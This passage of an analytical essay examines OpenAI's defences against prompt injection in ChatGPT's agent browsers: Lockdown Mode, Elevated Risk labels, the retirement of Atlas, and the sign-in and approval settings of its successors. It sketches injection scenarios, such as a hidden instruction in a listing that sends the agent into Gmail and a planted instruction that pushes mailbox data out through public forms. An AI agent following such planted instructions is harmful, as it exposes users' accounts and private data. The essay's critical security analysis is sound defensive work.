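OpenAI called Lockdown Mode "not necessary for most users". It intended the mode for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, who face more advanced threats, and at first offered it only on plans for large organisations, schools and healthcare providers. On 4 June it extended the mode to personal accounts, including free ones. Stuckey said the mode was "not meant for everyone" but was worth the lost features for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

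This is a reasonable view of attacks aimed at one person, since few criminals will spend weeks preparing an email for someone with nothing unusual to steal, but it is less convincing for attacks that take no extra effort to repeat. A spammer who sends the same planted instruction to a million inboxes doesn't need to know which ones belong to executives. Most users would probably have turned Lockdown Mode off within a day anyway, because it removes much of what they pay for. Willison (2026) liked the design because sending data out is by far the easiest of the lethal trifecta's three conditions to restrict without making an AI system much less useful. But personal users could only turn the restrictions on or off together, though they could turn them off for a single chat. They couldn't, for example, keep Deep Research and give up the other features.

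### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI announced its "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* lists prompt injection as the most common risk among the labelled features. OpenAI's example is the setting that gives Codex internet access, where the label comes with an explanation of what changes and when the access is appropriate.

OpenAI offers the labelled features on an "early access basis", without the standard warranties that cover its other services, and tells users to turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. The label doesn't include a failure rate, which would help users decide whether to accept those risks.

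In its February post, OpenAI promised to remove labels once the risks were low enough for general use. It made a weaker commitment on its help page, where it wrote only that it "may" remove them once the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". Neither condition specifies a test and a score that would let anyone check whether it has been met.

### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would retire its Atlas browser, which would stop working on 9 August. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work and wrote that the new browsing features built on what it had learned from Atlas. In a statement quoted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

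Press coverage gave commercial reasons for the closure of Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described it as part of a plan to merge OpenAI's products into one desktop app and drop side projects, as it had already done with its video app, Sora. PPC Land pointed to low usage. One security company measured Atlas at 20.3% of web traffic from AI agents in May 2026, compared with about 47% for Perplexity's Comet.

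None of these accounts gives prompt injection as the reason for Atlas's closure. The Next Web mentioned that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials, but it treated this as a problem with AI browsers in general. The only security issue OpenAI raised in its closure notice was that a discontinued browser may stop receiving updates. OpenAI also mostly expanded what its next agents could do, which it probably would not have done if it had closed Atlas because the agent was too dangerous.

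### The browsers that replaced Atlas

OpenAI moved the agent's work to three places: a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a Chrome extension, and a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. Settings that matter for prompt injection differ between these and Atlas.

| Product | Accounts the agent starts with | Access to a new website | OpenAI's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | All those signed in, unless the user chose logged-out mode | Users could hide individual sites from ChatGPT | Safeguards "will not stop every attack" |
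| Built-in browser, desktop app | None until the user signs in there | Asks by default | "Treat website content as untrusted" |
| Chrome extension | Those signed in to in Chrome | Asks by default | "Elevated Risk" on the option to stop asking |
| Cloud browser, November 2026 | None until the user signs in there | Asks by default | Safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" |

According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT now asks before it uses a site that the user hasn't already allowed, which is a real improvement over Atlas. Suppose a user wants help comparing apartments, and one listing contains a hidden instruction to open Gmail. In Atlas, an agent that fell for it could have gone straight to the signed-in mailbox. Now ChatGPT would ask first, and a request to open Gmail during an apartment search should look odd. Anthropic, by contrast, had moved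 towards automatic approval in Chrome. OpenAI's check doesn't protect someone who has already told ChatGPT it may always use Gmail.

Two of the three browsers also start without any signed-in accounts, much as logged-out mode did. OpenAI recommends the third, the Chrome extension, for tasks that need the user's existing sign-ins. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* gives LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail as examples. The extension is the closest successor to Atlas, but it adds site-by-site approval. It must also ask each time it needs the user's browsing history, and users can't turn that request off.

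OpenAI dropped some of the limits it had advertised for Atlas. The Atlas agent couldn't download files, but ChatGPT can in the built-in browser, where it "may ask" before saving one. The Atlas agent also couldn't access other programs on the computer, but with a plugin described in OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can click and type in whichever desktop apps the user allows. OpenAI had restricted agent mode to paying customers, but it made the new desktop app, including its Work mode, available on every plan.

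### The limit that lasted seven weeks

The cloud browser is the clearest example of how OpenAI applied a firm limit. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could not sign in to websites or make payments, and a task stopped if a site required either. The agent was in effect permanently in logged-out mode, so a prompt injection on a web page could not get it into a user's account.

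Even then, the restriction left a gap because ChatGPT could combine the cloud browser with connected apps. For example, it could take a parcel's details from the user's email and enter them on a public tracking page. It could also fill in public forms to ask businesses for quotes. An attacker might therefore have used an injected instruction to try to send something from the mailbox through a form, although OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask the user before taking actions with serious consequences.

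On 25 August, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI let the cloud browser sign in to users' accounts. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a form that the browser's model can't read. This protects the password well, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* pointed out that the cookie it keeps is enough to enter the account without a password or a second security code.

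OpenAI had written that the browser couldn't sign in "at launch", so it probably always planned to lift the limit. The change was therefore less of a reversal, but the wording also suggests that OpenAI saw the limit as a stage in the release rather than a necessary safeguard against the risk.

ChatGPT's cloud browser has no equivalent of Watch Mode. The November version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advertises that tasks continue after the user closes their computer. The browser pauses for a sign-in or a confirmation, such as before a payment, but nobody needs to watch the steps in between. ChatGPT Work can also start tasks in response to events. One of OpenAI's examples is updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email, so a stranger can start the agent by sending a message. For important actions that involve connected tools, OpenAI added "Auto-review", in which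 another of its models checks the action first, though that model could also make mistakes.

### Learning from experience or leaving it to users

A sympathetic reading of these decisions is that OpenAI accepted a known risk, told people about it and added firmer limits as it learned. Lockdown Mode and site-by-site approval support this reading, and both give some protection even when the model follows an injected instruction. OpenAI also explained its reasoning in February, writing that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide "whether and how" to use the features. On that view, protections should be optional because a journalist with confidential sources and a student ordering groceries shouldn't have to accept the same restrictions.

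The harsher reading is that OpenAI released Atlas first, left users to manage the risk and made its strongest protection, Lockdown Mode, optional. That description is hard to dispute. Lockdown Mode arrived nearly four months after Atlas and reached personal accounts only about nine weeks before Atlas closed. Much of the critics' objection was that users had to choose logged-out mode, judge which sites to trust and watch the agent. It is still unclear whether OpenAI could have known better at the time.

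OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, already worked in a separate browser and entered only the accounts that users signed in to for it. Atlas dropped that separation three months later in favour of speed and convenience, and the built-in and cloud browsers restored it in 2026. OpenAI therefore didn't need ten months of experience with Atlas to come up with that design. The sympathetic reading, that OpenAI learned from running Atlas, is more plausible for Lockdown Mode, which has no obvious predecessor among OpenAI's products, and for the Chrome extension, which kept the convenience of Atlas but made the agent ask before it entered each site.

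OpenAI's decisions matched its warnings to users more closely than its advice to developers. It warned that attacks would sometimes succeed, and it kept offering people ways to protect themselves. But at launch it gave the Atlas agent default access to every account the user was signed in to, which a developer who expected some attacks to succeed would have tried hardest to avoid. The later browsers have safer defaults for account access, but OpenAI also gave their agents more to do in those accounts and gave people less reason to watch them.
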